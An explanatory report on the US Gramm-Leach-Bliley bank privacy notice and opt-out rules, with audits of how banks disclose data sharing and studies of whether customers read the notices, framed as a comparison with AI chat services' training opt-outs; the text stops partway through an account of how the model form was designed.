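# Bank privacy notices as a model for AI training disclosures: does notice-and-choice protect users?

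## What does the GLBA Privacy Rule require?

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) is a 1999 US federal law on the financial industry. Its Privacy Rule requires banks and other financial institutions to give customers a notice of how they collect and share personal financial information, and to let them opt out of some of that sharing. Institutions have had to comply since July 1, 2001. A person who opens a checking account receives this notice, often on a standard two-page form. If the bank shares data with certain outside companies, the notice includes a way to opt out, such as a toll-free number. The bank shares the data unless the customer opts out.

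AI chat services have a similar arrangement. The company's privacy policy discloses that it may use conversations to train its models, and most consumer services offer a setting that switches this off. The company typically uses the conversations unless the person opts out. Under this kind of regulation, called notice-and-choice, a company may use personal data if it discloses the use and offers people a way to refuse. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a study of bank privacy policies, points out that US consumer privacy law relies on this approach.

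Training on conversations means using what people type or upload, and the service's replies, to adjust the company's models. A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine which words are likely to come next in any stretch of text. During training, software compares the model's predictions for a passage with the words that really follow, then shifts the numbers slightly to make those words more probable. Engineers repeat this over enormous amounts of text, which can include conversations. If a user marks a reply as helpful, the company can also use that rating to make similar replies more likely in a later version.

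When the service answers a question, the model processes the earlier messages in the chat, but the numbers that make up the model don't change. Training is a separate step, in which the company gathers stored conversations, filters them and runs them through the process above. A training opt-out keeps a user's conversations out of that step, though the company may still store them.

The GLBA opt-out applies when a bank discloses customer data to someone else. A bank does not need to give customers an opt-out under the GLBA when it studies their payments to decide whom to offer a loan. AI training is likewise a company's use of data it already holds.

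### Who and what the rule covers

Under the statute's core provision, the U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information*, a financial institution may not disclose nonpublic personal information to a nonaffiliated third party without first giving notice and, outside certain exceptions, a chance to refuse. A nonaffiliated third party is a company not under common ownership or control with the institution. Four banking agencies published their detailed rules in the Federal Register (2000) after receiving 8,126 comments. Several thousand came from individuals, virtually all of whom wanted more protection than the agencies had proposed.

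In 2011 most of the rule-writing power passed to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which reissued the rules as Regulation P. The eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011) contains the current text. Other agencies keep parallel rules for securities firms, futures firms and some car dealers. The term "financial institution" includes payday lenders, tax preparers and debt collectors as well as banks. It also includes a shop that issues its own credit card, but not one that only accepts other companies' cards.

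Regulation P treats consumers and customers differently. A consumer is an individual who obtains a financial product or service mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Someone who applies for a car loan is a consumer even if the bank turns the application down. A customer is a consumer with a continuing relationship, such as a deposit account or a loan. Someone who uses a bank's ATM to withdraw money from an account held elsewhere is a consumer but not a customer of that bank.

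A bank must give every customer an initial privacy notice, whatever it does with their data. It must give one to a consumer who is not a customer only if it plans to disclose that person's information to a nonaffiliated third party for purposes other than processing transactions, meeting legal duties and the like. In that case, the bank can provide a short notice that explains how to get the full one. The rule does not protect people when they borrow for a business or a farm.

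The GLBA Privacy Rule covers "nonpublic personal information." This includes anything a person gives the institution to get a financial product, anything that results from a transaction between them, and anything else the institution obtains about the person while providing the product. Account balances, overdraft history, card purchases and the fact that someone is a customer all count. A list also counts if the bank used nonpublic financial information to compile it. For example, a list of account holders' names and street addresses is nonpublic even if those names and addresses are in the telephone book. Aggregate figures with no names, addresses or account numbers fall outside the definition.

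### When the notice is due and what goes into it

The bank must give the initial notice no later than the start of the customer relationship, with a few exceptions, such as when a customer opens an account by telephone and agrees to receive the notice later. After that, the bank must generally give one notice every 12 consecutive months. It may use the calendar year as that period, in which case a customer who opens an account in year one must get an annual notice by December 31 of year two. The bank must ordinarily send a revised notice and offer a new chance to opt out before it discloses a new category of information or sends information to a new category of outside company.

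In the notice the bank has to describe:

- the categories of information it collects and the categories it discloses
- the categories of affiliates and outside companies that receive the information
- what it discloses about former customers
- any sharing with service providers and joint marketing partners, in a separate statement
- the right to opt out and how to use it
- how it protects the information

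The rule requires banks to describe their data sharing only by category. A bank that shares data with "non-financial companies" can give retailers, airlines and magazine publishers as examples without naming any firm. It may also list sharing that it does not do now but might do later. A bank that reserves the right to disclose everything it collects can say so without listing categories of data. Someone who reads a lawful notice carefully may therefore still not know which companies have the data.

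The notice must be "clear and conspicuous". Regulation P defines this to mean that people can reasonably be expected to understand the notice, and that its design draws attention to what the information is and why it matters. The agencies acknowledged in the Federal Register that this definition went beyond the phrase's usual meaning in consumer law. The bank must deliver the notice so that each consumer can reasonably be expected to receive actual notice, on paper or, if the consumer agrees, electronically. Mailing a copy to the consumer's last known address is enough, but posting a sign in the branch or explaining the notice by telephone is not. Once the notice is delivered, the rule does not require the bank to find out whether anyone read it.

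### How the opt-out works

Outside the exceptions, a bank may disclose a consumer's information to a nonaffiliated third party only if it has given the consumer the initial notice, an opt-out notice and a reasonable opportunity to refuse, and the consumer has not refused. A consumer who does not respond counts as not having refused. When the agencies were designing the standard form in the late 2000s, consumer advocates and other commenters suggested changing the default to opt-in or creating a single opt-out registry like the one for telemarketing calls, but the agencies did neither.

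eCFR examples show what a reasonable means of refusing looks like: a check-off box on a form, a reply form enclosed with the notice, a web page for customers who have agreed to electronic delivery, or a toll-free number. A bank fails the test if the only way to opt out is for consumers to write their own letter. It may insist on one particular method, provided that the method is reasonable for that consumer.

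In the rule's standard examples, a reasonable time to opt out is 30 days. The period runs from the date the bank mails the notice or, for an account opened online, from the date the customer acknowledges receiving it. In a one-off transaction, such as the purchase of a cashier's check, the bank may ask the customer to decide on the spot.

A consumer can opt out at any time, even after the 30 days. The bank must comply as soon as reasonably practicable, and the opt-out stays in force until the consumer revokes it. It stops further disclosure of information collected both before and after the request, but the rule gives the consumer no way to recall records that the bank has already passed on. Someone who closes an account and later returns as a new customer has to opt out again. Either holder of a joint account can opt out, and the bank may not wait for both to do so.

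### Sharing that needs no opt-out

Much of a bank's sharing with outside companies falls under three sets of exceptions. The set with the broadest everyday use covers transactions that the consumer has requested or authorized. It lets a bank send data to companies that clear checks, settle card payments, print statements or service loans, and give loan records to investors when it sells them the loans.

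Another set of exceptions covers legal duties and protection against loss. It permits disclosure to credit bureaus, auditors, courts, law enforcement and the buyer of a business unit, as well as disclosure to prevent fraud or with the consumer's consent. For all of these, the bank only has to say in general terms that it shares information for "everyday business purposes" or "as permitted by law".

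The exception for service providers and joint marketing is more contentious. It lets a bank give nonpublic personal information, without offering an opt-out, to an outside company that performs services for it, including marketing the bank's own products. The same applies to sharing with another financial institution under a written contract to jointly offer, endorse or sponsor a financial product. In both cases the bank must disclose the practice in its notice and bind the recipient by contract to use the data only for the purpose for which the bank shared it. When the agencies drafted the original rule, 33 state attorneys general asked them to add consumer protections to the joint marketing provision.

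Under this exception, whether customers can opt out can depend on the form of a contract. The CFPB's *Amendment to the Annual Privacy Notice Requirement Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2014) gives the example of a bank selling its mortgage customers' names and addresses to an unaffiliated home insurer, which customers can opt out of. If the bank instead signs a joint agreement with the insurer and endorses its policy, it can share the same information and customers can't opt out. The agreement does give customers some protection, since the insurer may then use the list only for the joint offer.

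Some limits apply whether or not a customer opts out. A company that receives customer data to process accounts cannot use it for its own marketing. A company that receives data outside the exceptions can pass it to another outside party only if the bank could lawfully have shared it with that party directly. With narrow exceptions, a bank may not give an outside company account numbers for telemarketing, direct mail or email marketing.

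### Affiliates and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The GLBA opt-out does not cover sharing with affiliates, which are companies under common ownership or control with the bank. The GLBA requires the bank only to disclose this sharing. Two opt-outs for affiliates come from an older statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the reports they sell.

A bank can freely give its affiliates information about its own transactions and experiences with a customer, such as whether she pays her mortgage on time. Other information, such as her income or a credit score from a credit bureau, could count as a "consumer report" and subject the bank to duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). The FCRA removes that risk if the bank tells the customer about the sharing and lets her opt out.

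The other opt-out covers marketing by the affiliate. An affiliate that receives such data, including transaction history, may not use it to solicit the customer unless she has had notice and a chance to refuse. This opt-out does not limit the sharing itself. A bank may offer it in the GLBA notice or in a separate one. If the bank uses the standard GLBA form, the opt-out must last indefinitely. In a separate notice, the bank may set an end date, and the CFPB has a model renewal form for customers whose opt-out is about to expire.

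States can add stricter rules. Vermont requires a consumer's consent before a bank shares certain information with affiliates, and California requires explicit consent for some marketing-related sharing with third parties.

### The model form

At first, each bank designed its own notice. Many were long and complex, and even banks with identical practices described them so differently that customers could not easily compare the banks. In 2006 Congress told the regulators to produce a standard form. After several rounds of consumer testing, eight agencies issued it in the Federal Register's *Final Model Privacy Form Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2009). The form is voluntary, but a bank that uses it properly has a safe harbor, meaning regulators treat its notice as meeting the content requirements.

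The form has two pages in type of at least 10 points. Its title is "What does [name of financial institution] do with your personal information?" Researchers had found that the words "privacy notice" and "privacy policy" put people off reading, because people took them to mean that the bank did not share their information. Three short boxes below the title are headed "Why?", "What?" and "How?". In the "What?" box, the bank lists Social Security numbers and five other types of data from a fixed menu. The disclosure table follows, then instructions for opting out, if the bank offers any opt-out, and a contact for questions. The second page has frequently asked questions and definitions of affiliates, nonaffiliates and joint marketing.

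The table lists seven reasons for sharing, one per row. The bank answers yes or no in the middle column to whether it shares for that reason, and it must answer yes even if it only wants to keep the option of sharing. It states in the right-hand column whether the customer can limit the sharing. The instructions in the CFPB's *Appendix to Part 1016* link each row to a legal provision.

| Reason on the form | What it covers | Must the bank offer an opt-out? |
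|---|---|---|
| For our everyday business purposes | Processing, servicing, legal duties, most service providers | No |
| For our marketing purposes | Service providers that help market the bank's own products | No, but it may |
| For joint marketing with other financial companies | Partners under a joint agreement | No, but it may |
| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: transactions and experiences | The bank's own record of dealings with the customer | No, but it may |
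| For our affiliates' everyday business purposes: creditworthiness | Other data, such as credit scores | Yes, under the FCRA |
| For our affiliates to market to you | Affiliates' use of shared data for solicitations | Yes, under the FCRA |
| For nonaffiliates to market to you | Disclosure to outside companies beyond the exceptions | Yes, under the GLBA |

Only the last of the form's seven rows covers the opt-out created by the GLBA itself. A bank can omit the sixth row, on marketing by affiliates, if no affiliate uses the data that way or if the bank sends the affiliate marketing notice separately. The other six rows appear on every form, even if the bank shares very little, so that customers can compare what their bank does with what the law allows any bank to do.

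Some banks objected that a yes-or-no table was too crude because their practices differed from product to product. The agencies answered that such a bank could either use the same practices for all its products or send a separate notice for each set of products. They also declined to add "as permitted by law" to the first row, because research had found that the phrase confused and worried consumers. But the short wording means that customers never see the two long lists of exceptions that "everyday business purposes" stands for.

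### Relief from the annual notice

Banks long complained about the cost of mailing the same notice every year, arguing that customers mostly ignored it. Consumer groups replied that the mailing reminded customers of rights they had not yet used. A 2013 CFPB study of seven banks found some evidence for both views. The banks thought few customers read the notices, but those with call centers reported more calls about privacy after each mailing.

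As a compromise, the 2014 rule let a bank post its annual notice on its website instead of mailing it. To qualify, the bank had to use the model form, have made no changes to its notice, and meet any affiliate marketing duty through a different notice. Its sharing also could not trigger the GLBA opt-out or the FCRA opt-out for creditworthiness data. Once a year, the bank had to tell customers, on a statement or other document, where to find the notice, and it had to mail a copy within ten days to anyone who phoned for one.

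Congress went further in December 2015, when a provision attached to a highway bill exempted institutions from the annual notice if they share nonpublic personal information with nonaffiliated third parties only under the exceptions and have not changed their disclosure practices since their last notice. The CFPB's *Amendment to the Annual Privacy Notice Requirement Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act* (2018) added this exemption to Regulation P and removed the web-posting option, which the bureau expected no one to need any more.

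The relief therefore covers banks whose customers have no GLBA opt-out to exercise. Before the 2014 rule, a banking trade association arguing for relief said that 75% of banks kept within the exceptions and had left their notices unchanged. Banks that share data with joint marketing partners qualify, because joint marketing is one of the exceptions. Banks that share creditworthiness data with affiliates can also qualify, because the first condition concerns only nonaffiliated companies. Their customers may be told of the right to stop that sharing only once, when they open an account. Every bank must still provide initial notices. A bank that loses the exemption because it changes its practices must resume annual notices, in some cases within 100 days of the change.

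### A worked example

Suppose a bank called Fernhollow has a customer named Dana with a checking account, a debit card and a mortgage. The bank uses the model form with all seven rows and offers only the opt-outs that federal law requires.

When Dana pays for groceries, Fernhollow sends her card number and the amount to an outside card processor. Fernhollow discloses this only in general terms, in the "everyday business purposes" row of its privacy notice, and she can prevent it only by not using the card. The processor is not allowed to use the data to market anything to her.

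Fernhollow also sends data to its insurance arm, an affiliate, and discloses this in the notice. Dana can stop the bank from sharing the credit score it obtained when she applied, but not its record of her mortgage payments. Separately, she can forbid the insurance arm to use either of them to sell her a policy. If she makes only that last choice, the insurance arm still receives both.

The joint marketing partner is an outside credit card company that offers a card with Fernhollow under a written contract. Dana can see in the third row that the bank shares information for joint marketing, and on page two that its partners include credit card companies, though not which ones. The law gives her no right to opt out of this sharing, though Fernhollow may choose to let her.

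Finally, Fernhollow sells the names and addresses of its mortgage customers to an outside furniture retailer. Congress wrote the GLBA opt-out for this kind of sharing. The bank must disclose it in the last row and give Dana a reasonable time to refuse, which for a mailed notice means 30 days. If she does nothing, the bank can then give her name to the retailer. If she opts out a year later, the bank must take her off future lists, but the retailer can keep the one it has.

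The sale to the retailer also requires Fernhollow to send Dana a notice every year. If the bank ended that deal and sent one updated notice, it could stop the annual notices, and it would still share her data with the processor, the insurance arm and the credit card company.

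## How much data sharing can a bank customer stop?

Few real banks say they give customer data to outside companies like Fernhollow's furniture retailer. Between October 2024 and January 2025, Xian and colleagues collected the privacy policies of 2,073 large US banks from the Federal Reserve's list of commercial banks with more than $300 million in assets. Their sample excludes credit unions and the smallest banks, but the banks in it hold 97.3% of the assets of all federally insured commercial banks. They found 2,002 usable GLBA notices, extracted the answers from most of the disclosure tables with a language model, and checked the results by hand.

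Only 65 banks, about 3% of those whose notices had the relevant row, said they share data with nonaffiliates for those companies' own marketing. Far more said they share data for joint marketing (879 banks, or 44%) and for their own marketing (1,542, or 77%). Another 329 disclosures covered sharing for affiliates' marketing. Xian and colleagues put this at 16% of all notices, but banks may omit that row, and the share is 31% among the 1,070 notices that include it. Overall, 1,636 banks (82%) answered yes to at least one of these four marketing purposes.

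The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 60 notices from banks and credit unions that use the model form. GAO's *Consumer Privacy* (2020) lists how many of the notices offered an opt-out for each kind of sharing.

| Reason for sharing | Xian and colleagues: banks that share | GAO: institutions that share, of 60 | GAO: how many of those offer an opt-out |
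|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday business purposes | not counted | 60 | 0 |
| The bank's own marketing | 1,542 of 2,002 (77%) | 52 | 5 |
| Joint marketing | 879 of 2,002 (44%) | 43 | 2 |
| Affiliates' everyday business: transactions and experiences | not counted | 43 | 2 |
| Affiliates' everyday business: creditworthiness | not counted | 28 | 28 |
| Affiliates' marketing | 329 of 1,070 (31%) | 32 | 32 |
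| Nonaffiliates' marketing | 65 of 1,925 (3%) | 8 | 8 |

Banks offer opt-outs where the law requires them and rarely elsewhere. Every institution in GAO's sample that had to offer an opt-out did so, as did almost all of those in Xian and colleagues' sample. For joint marketing, where the law doesn't require an opt-out, Xian and colleagues report a rate of 6.0%. This could mean 6% of the banks that do joint marketing or 6% of all notices, in which case about one in seven banks that do joint marketing offers an opt-out. GAO's count of two in 43 fits the first reading better.

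Only 367 of the 2,073 banks offered any opt-out in their GLBA notice. At least 1,269 disclose some marketing-related sharing but give customers no way in the notice to stop any of it. Some of that sharing is fairly harmless, since a bank has to answer yes to sharing data for its own marketing even if it only hires a vendor to email its own offers to customers. But in joint marketing, the data goes to a company with its own product to sell.

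Only 65 banks disclose the kind of sharing that the GLBA's own opt-out applies to, so most of the 367 banks can't be offering that opt-out. Instead, they mostly offer the FCRA opt-outs for affiliates.

These figures are for banks rather than customers, and large banks share data more widely. In GAO's sample, seven of the 29 institutions with over $10 billion in assets shared data with nonaffiliates for marketing, compared with one of the 31 smaller ones. One bank told GAO it had about a dozen such partners, and its notice listed categories such as retailers, auto dealers and membership clubs. The share of Americans whose bank passes data to outside marketers is therefore probably well above 3%.

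How much sharing is restricted also depends on where the customer lives. California requires explicit consent for some of this sharing, and Xian and colleagues found 300 banks whose notices promise further limits for Californians. In the most common wording, the bank says it will not share personal information with nonaffiliates, either for their own marketing or for joint marketing, without the customer's authorization. Many banks can evidently run joint marketing on an opt-in basis when a state requires it, yet few even let customers elsewhere opt out of it.

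### How customers opt out

Customers who have an opt-out can usually use it by phone. Of the 367 banks with an opt-out in their GLBA notice, 307 accept requests by phone, and 114 of those accept them no other way. Another 43 accept them only by mail. Just 139 banks, or 38%, provide a web link. A few take requests by email or at a branch.

All of these methods can be lawful, but Xian and colleagues call them "unnecessarily cumbersome". The criticism seems fair for the banks that accept only mail, though some customers may find a toll-free call easier than a web form.

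The law professor Peter Swire was the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy when Congress passed the GLBA. In *Comment on Interagency Proposal to Consider Alternative Forms of Privacy Notices* (2004), he told regulators that any channel secure enough for financial transactions should also be secure enough for opting out. Under that standard, a bank that lets customers move money on its website would have to let them refuse data sharing there too.

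The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, looked at online opt-outs in July 2001, the month compliance became mandatory. Its *Online Banking Privacy* examined the policies of 100 institutions that let consumers do some or all of their business online. Fewer than a third of those with an opt-out let customers use it online. Community First told customers to call a toll-free number to request a form, wait for it in the mail, and mail it back completed at their own expense. Six other banks had customers print a form from the website and mail it in. First Union, by contrast, had a secure online form in English and Spanish, and a bilingual hotline for anyone who preferred to call.

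The 2001 sample included mortgage companies and insurers, so it is not directly comparable with the 2,073 banks. Still, a rise from under a third to 38% is small given how many other services banks moved online over the same period.

### Sharing that the GLBA notice leaves out

A customer who reads only the GLBA notice may also underestimate how much the bank shares. Many banks now publish other policies, such as a general privacy policy, one for their mobile app or one for California residents. Xian and colleagues found 915 banks with a GLBA notice and at least one other policy. Of these, 505 (55%) answered "no" to some kind of marketing-related sharing in the GLBA notice but disclosed related sharing in another document.

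Most of these mismatches involve cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. If a bank lets an advertising company place a cookie on its site, that company can recognize the same browser elsewhere and show it ads. The bank may describe this in its website policy while truthfully answering "no" in the last row of its GLBA notice.

Both answers can be true because the GLBA notice covers less than its wording suggests. It applies only to nonpublic personal information, which is tied to a financial product or service. The pages someone views while comparing credit cards may not qualify, nor may their phone's location. The row on nonaffiliates is narrower still because it leaves out sharing with outside companies that promote the bank's own products. But the form uses the term "personal information" without explaining what it excludes, so a customer could reasonably read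 "no" as a promise that the bank shares no data with outside marketers.

Xian and colleagues attribute the mismatches to this narrow scope rather than to lawbreaking, and their breakdown mostly supports them. Of the 1,860 banks that denied sharing with nonaffiliates, 494 disclosed some related sharing elsewhere. Of those, 333 allowed outside analytics cookies, which can be used just to measure how visitors use a site, and 195 allowed marketing cookies. A bank could be counted in more than one group. The 55% figure therefore includes some banks whose only inconsistency is using an outside company to count visitors.

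Other cases are harder to explain. In their other policies, 140 of the 494 banks said that they share personal information for marketing, and 17 disclosed selling data as California law defines a sale. Policies like these rarely specify the type of data, so an outsider can't tell whether account information is included. The legal boundary is also less clear than the explanation implies. Regulation P covers information collected through a cookie if the bank obtains it about a consumer while providing a financial product, so data about a casual website visitor is more clearly outside the rule than data about a logged-in customer.

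Comparing documents also misses sharing that a bank doesn't disclose in any of them. When the researchers loaded each bank's website, they found marketing cookies from outside companies at 1,252 banks, or 60%. Only 184 of those banks mentioned the practice in any of their policies.

Banks don't consistently let customers opt out of this other sharing. Of the 332 banks that disclosed using third-party marketing or analytics cookies, 43 had a cookie control on their site. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts data covered by the GLBA, but it lets Californians opt out of having their other data sold or shared for targeted advertising across websites. Of the 45 banks that acknowledged such selling or sharing, 22 neither provided the required opt-out link nor responded to the browser signal that lets people opt out automatically. Banks complied far better with the GLBA's opt-out requirements.

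Some banks use wording that sounds protective but rules out very little sharing. In policies outside the GLBA table, 115 banks said they don't share information "except as permitted by law" or something similar, but the law permits a great deal of sharing. Of these banks, 96 disclosed marketing-related sharing in their GLBA notice.

The researchers suggest that regulators add a line to the model form saying that it covers only financial information, and mention a bank's other policies on the first page. In 2020, GAO recommended that the CFPB update the form and consider requiring more detail about the companies that receive data. The bureau neither agreed nor disagreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

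### What has improved since 2001

Banks have become better at disclosing the opt-outs they owe customers. In a 2001 survey of 100 institutions, the Center for Democracy and Technology found ten, mostly smaller insurance and mortgage brokers, that neither offered an opt-out nor ruled out the sharing that would require one.

Sheng and Cranor (2006), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of US Financial Privacy Legislation*, compared privacy policies from before and after the law. The notices had become more complete, but the choices they offered had not changed significantly. Large banks and credit card companies did little more than the law required, shared extensively with affiliates and used its exceptions to share with outside companies without offering a choice. Retailers, which had no comparable federal duty, tended to give people better choices about third-party sharing.

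The model form made much larger audits possible, because software can read a standard table. Lorrie Cranor, Pedro Leon and Blase Ur, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for notices from 19,329 financial institutions and found 6,191 that used the form. Vice's *New Bank Privacy Tool Exposes Opaque, Possibly Illegal Sharing Policies* (2016) quotes their finding that about 100 institutions, or 2%, disclosed sharing that requires an opt-out but told customers they couldn't limit it, which breaks the law. In a smaller pilot published in 2013, the team had found 24 such institutions and contacted them. Some replied that the notice was wrong and that they didn't share data that way.

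Xian and colleagues report a lower rate of violations than Cranor's team did about ten years earlier. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since the earlier one included credit unions and small banks with fewer compliance staff. But it is fairly clear that banks' practices have improved since 2001. Notices now follow a common format, and banks rarely deny customers an opt-out that the law requires.

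Customers' choices have not grown nearly as much. Of the 60 institutions whose notices GAO examined in 2020, 43 did joint marketing and two let customers refuse it. This would fit Sheng and Cranor's description of banks that do the minimum and use the exceptions.

All of these audits look mainly at what banks publish, so they can't show whether a bank that accepts an opt-out then keeps the customer off its lists. Bank officials told GAO that their staff check whether outside companies honor opt-outs. But federal examiners did not routinely test for this between 2014 and 2018 because they considered the risk low. One violation they did find was at a bank where some customers who had opted out were still in an outside company's marketing programs.

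### Did the notices change what banks do?

Swire (2002) made the best case for the GLBA rule in *The Surprising Virtues of the New Financial Privacy Law*. He argued that the notices mainly affected the institutions that had to write them, and thought this would hold even if no customer opted out. The argument doesn't depend on customers reading the notices either.

A bank has to find out what data it shares before it can describe that sharing accurately, and many institutions did this for the first time when they drafted their privacy notices. According to the *Summary of Presentation by Peter Swire* (2004), a record of a talk he gave to regulators, these institutions discovered that their practices differed from what they had thought. Some then changed their practices. Many also put someone in charge of privacy, often with the new title of chief privacy officer, so that anyone proposing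 a new use of customer data had to explain how it fitted the published policy. Regulators could hold a bank to its notice, so a false statement carried a legal risk.

Swire compared the result to an environmental law that prevents large toxic spills but allows small leaks. His example of a large spill was U.S. Bank, which had given a telemarketing company detailed records of hundreds of thousands of customers without telling them. He thought such sharing was much less likely once a bank had to publish its practices and had staff responsible for them.

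Swire had helped to shape the law from inside the White House, and most of his evidence came from conversations with people in the industry. His one public example was Bank of America, which decided to stop all sharing of customer data with third parties, even with an opt-out. The newspaper article he cites for this is headlined "Cost of Compliance Could Deter Data-Sharing", which suggests a simpler explanation, that the bank weighed the income from sharing against the expense of running an opt-out and decided it wasn't worth it. The law would still deserve credit, but for making one kind of sharing more expensive rather than for prompting banks to examine themselves. The rise of chief privacy officers is also hard to attribute to the GLBA alone, because IBM, Microsoft and AT&T created the same position around the same time.

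Today's low rate of sharing with nonaffiliates looks like good evidence for Swire. In 2001, 56 of the 100 institutions in the Center for Democracy and Technology's survey would share data with unaffiliated companies in some circumstances. In GAO's 2020 sample, eight of 60 would, and even among the larger institutions only seven of 29 would. The surveys covered different kinds of companies and sorted them differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large enough that some of it is probably real. Banks also have a continuing reason to avoid this kind of sharing, because it requires them to run an opt-out and to keep sending the annual notices that other banks have been able to skip since 2015.

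The 3% figure from 2025 is weaker evidence, because most of the banks it covers are small. Regulators told GAO that small institutions generally don't share data with nonaffiliates outside the exceptions. Many may never have done so, in which case the law didn't stop them. None of these audits measured how much data banks shared before the GLBA.

Joint marketing is a bigger problem for the argument. More than 13 times as many banks disclose it as disclose sharing for nonaffiliates' own marketing. The exception was already in heavy use in 2001, when 30 of the 44 institutions that said they didn't share with outside parties, as the law defined them, reserved the right to share with marketing partners. If the bank in the CFPB's home insurance example switched from selling a customer list to signing a joint agreement, its answer in the last row would change from "yes" to "no", but the insurer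 would still get the names. Xian and colleagues warn that banks may classify sharing as joint marketing to avoid the opt-out, but they have no direct evidence of this.

Swire himself criticized this exception and wanted Congress to repeal it. Lawmakers had added it late in negotiations, mainly to help small banks. A large financial group could offer insurance and mutual funds through its own affiliates, while a small bank had to rely on outside companies. Swire called the exception a "bait and switch" because the largest institutions soon used it too. The policy for the retail chain Target's credit card let the issuing bank share customers' balances, purchases and payment history with joint marketing partners. In GAO's sample, 22 of the 29 larger institutions did joint marketing, compared with 21 of the 31 smaller ones, so the exception does more than help small banks compete.

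Privacy notices have also changed form since Swire made his argument. He valued the length and detail of the early notices because a bank had to investigate its practices to write them, and he predicted that a short notice alone would be far less effective at prompting that scrutiny. He recommended a short notice for customers and a long one that regulators could enforce. Banks can now meet their GLBA disclosure duty with just the model form, which is a short notice.

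A bank can now complete much of its notice by choosing from preset wording. Of the 60 institutions in GAO's sample, 22 described how they collect data using only the examples already printed on the template. Some notices contain errors that a careful internal review would have caught. GAO describes a credit union whose notice said it shared data with affiliates when it had no affiliates, and some institutions told Cranor's team that their notices were mistaken. The undisclosed marketing cookies suggest that many banks also don't keep track of data flows that the form doesn't cover.

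Swire's claim is therefore most convincing for the first few years, when banks had to write detailed notices from scratch, and for the kind of sale that U.S. Bank had made. The law has probably helped keep such sales uncommon. The evidence doesn't show that banks share less data overall, and much of the remaining marketing-related sharing is of kinds that federal law gives customers no right to stop.

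## Do people read and understand bank privacy notices?

Swire's argument doesn't depend on customers, but the notices are also supposed to let customers decide for themselves, which they can do only if they read and understand the notices.

Financial companies sent out more than a billion notices in 2001, according to American Banker's *Opt-Out Notices Give No One a Thrill*. Each company chose its own format. FleetBoston, which had more than 20 million customers, enclosed most of its notices with account statements. Nordstrom, a department store chain with its own credit cards, sent glossy pastel panels with a picture of a laughing woman drinking a latte.

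Mark Hochhauser, a readability consultant, analyzed 60 of the first notices with several software programs and found an average reading level of grade 15.6, or the third to fourth year of college (*Lost in the Fine Print*, 2001). Literacy experts recommend a junior high school level for the general public, and only about a quarter of American adults had a college degree at the time. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences, the notices averaged 34 and the best scored 47, compared with a recommended 60. Arkansas, Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio already required insurance policies to score at least 40, a minimum that only ten of the 60 notices would have met.

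One credit union used a 77-word sentence to explain what it would stop sharing with affiliates. But regulators wrote some of the awkward language themselves. Their sample opt-out clause told customers who "prefer that we not disclose" their information that they could "direct us not to make those disclosures", and banks could safely comply by copying it.

Hochhauser measured the text and did not test any readers. A readability score can also miss a sentence's main problem, such as vagueness. Most of the notices contained a short statement that the company maintained "physical, electronic and procedural safeguards", from which few customers could have worked out what the company did.

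### What customers made of the first notices

The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group that published Hochhauser's study, began a campaign in January 2001 to educate people about the new law. It expected questions from people who had read their notices. Instead, most of the roughly 2,000 people who contacted it had heard about the notices in the news and realized they had ignored them.

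Friery and Givens (2001), in *Get Noticed*, divided these inquiries by how much each person knew. About 65% showed little knowledge of the law. Another 20–25% came from people who had seen notices but found them confusing. The remaining 10% or so came from people who understood the notices well and mostly complained about how hard it was to opt out. One of them spent two days going through files, sent ten letters, made five calls, and was still unsure what it all meant.

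Several people took the notice as a promise that the company would keep their data private. One thought customers had to return the form only if they wanted the company to share their information. Others believed they would lose the right to opt out after July 1, 2001, which was actually the deadline for the companies.

These people had contacted a privacy group that favored opt-in, usually after a worrying news report, so we can't infer much about bank customers in general from the percentages. The mistakes are more informative, because each would lead a customer to do nothing, and a bank treats a customer who does nothing as someone who hasn't refused.

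Industry surveys produced much more favorable results. BenefitsPRO's *Consumers satisfied with privacy disclosures SIA finds* (2001) describes a Harris poll of 1,001 adults commissioned by the Securities Industry Association. Of those who remembered receiving a notice, 67% said they read it, and 84% of those readers said they understood it. In the American Bankers Association's telephone survey of 1,000 consumers, two-thirds of those who recalled a notice said they had read it.

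Bankers' Hotline's *July 1, 2001 Passes Quietly* (2001) reports that 66% of all respondents to what was apparently the same bankers' survey either didn't remember getting a notice or got one and didn't read it. This figure and the earlier one can both be right if only about half of the respondents remembered getting a notice.

The answer also depends on what counts as reading. In another Harris survey that year, only 12% of 2,053 adults said they reviewed financial notices carefully, according to BenefitsPRO's *Educators and advocates tell financial industry how to clean up privacy notices* (2001). All of these figures are self-reported.

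By December 2001, complaints about the notices had led the eight agencies responsible for the rules to hold a public workshop on how to improve them. Howard Beales, the Federal Trade Commission's head of consumer protection, conceded in Bank Director's *Putting a Positive Spin on Privacy* that the first notices "didn't score very well" as consumer-friendly documents.

### How designers developed the model form

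In September 2004, six of the agencies hired Kleimann Communication Group, a document design firm, to find out why people didn't read or understand the notices and develop a better one. The firm's *Evolution of a Prototype Financial Privacy Notice* (2006) describes eight rounds of research with 66 people.

The work began with two focus groups of ten people each in Baltimore. Participants said they usually didn't read the notices, often because the type was too small, and some suspected that the banks had made it small on purpose. They also assumed that all banks shared data in the same way. One reasoned that bank policies ought to be much the same because the government regulates banks. Another said, "You cannot opt out ever of a privacy policy," a belief that gives a customer no reason to look for an opt-out.

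The designers next asked seven people which titles, wording and layouts they preferred, and tested early drafts on four more. Those drafts failed because people didn't know enough about data sharing to make sense of the details, so the designers added a short explanation at the start.

They then interviewed 35 people individually in San Francisco, Richmond, Austin, Boston and St. Louis. Each participant read a notice while thinking aloud, then answered questions about it and compared banks with different practices. The designers revised the notice after each city. Many participants wanted more information in a shorter document.

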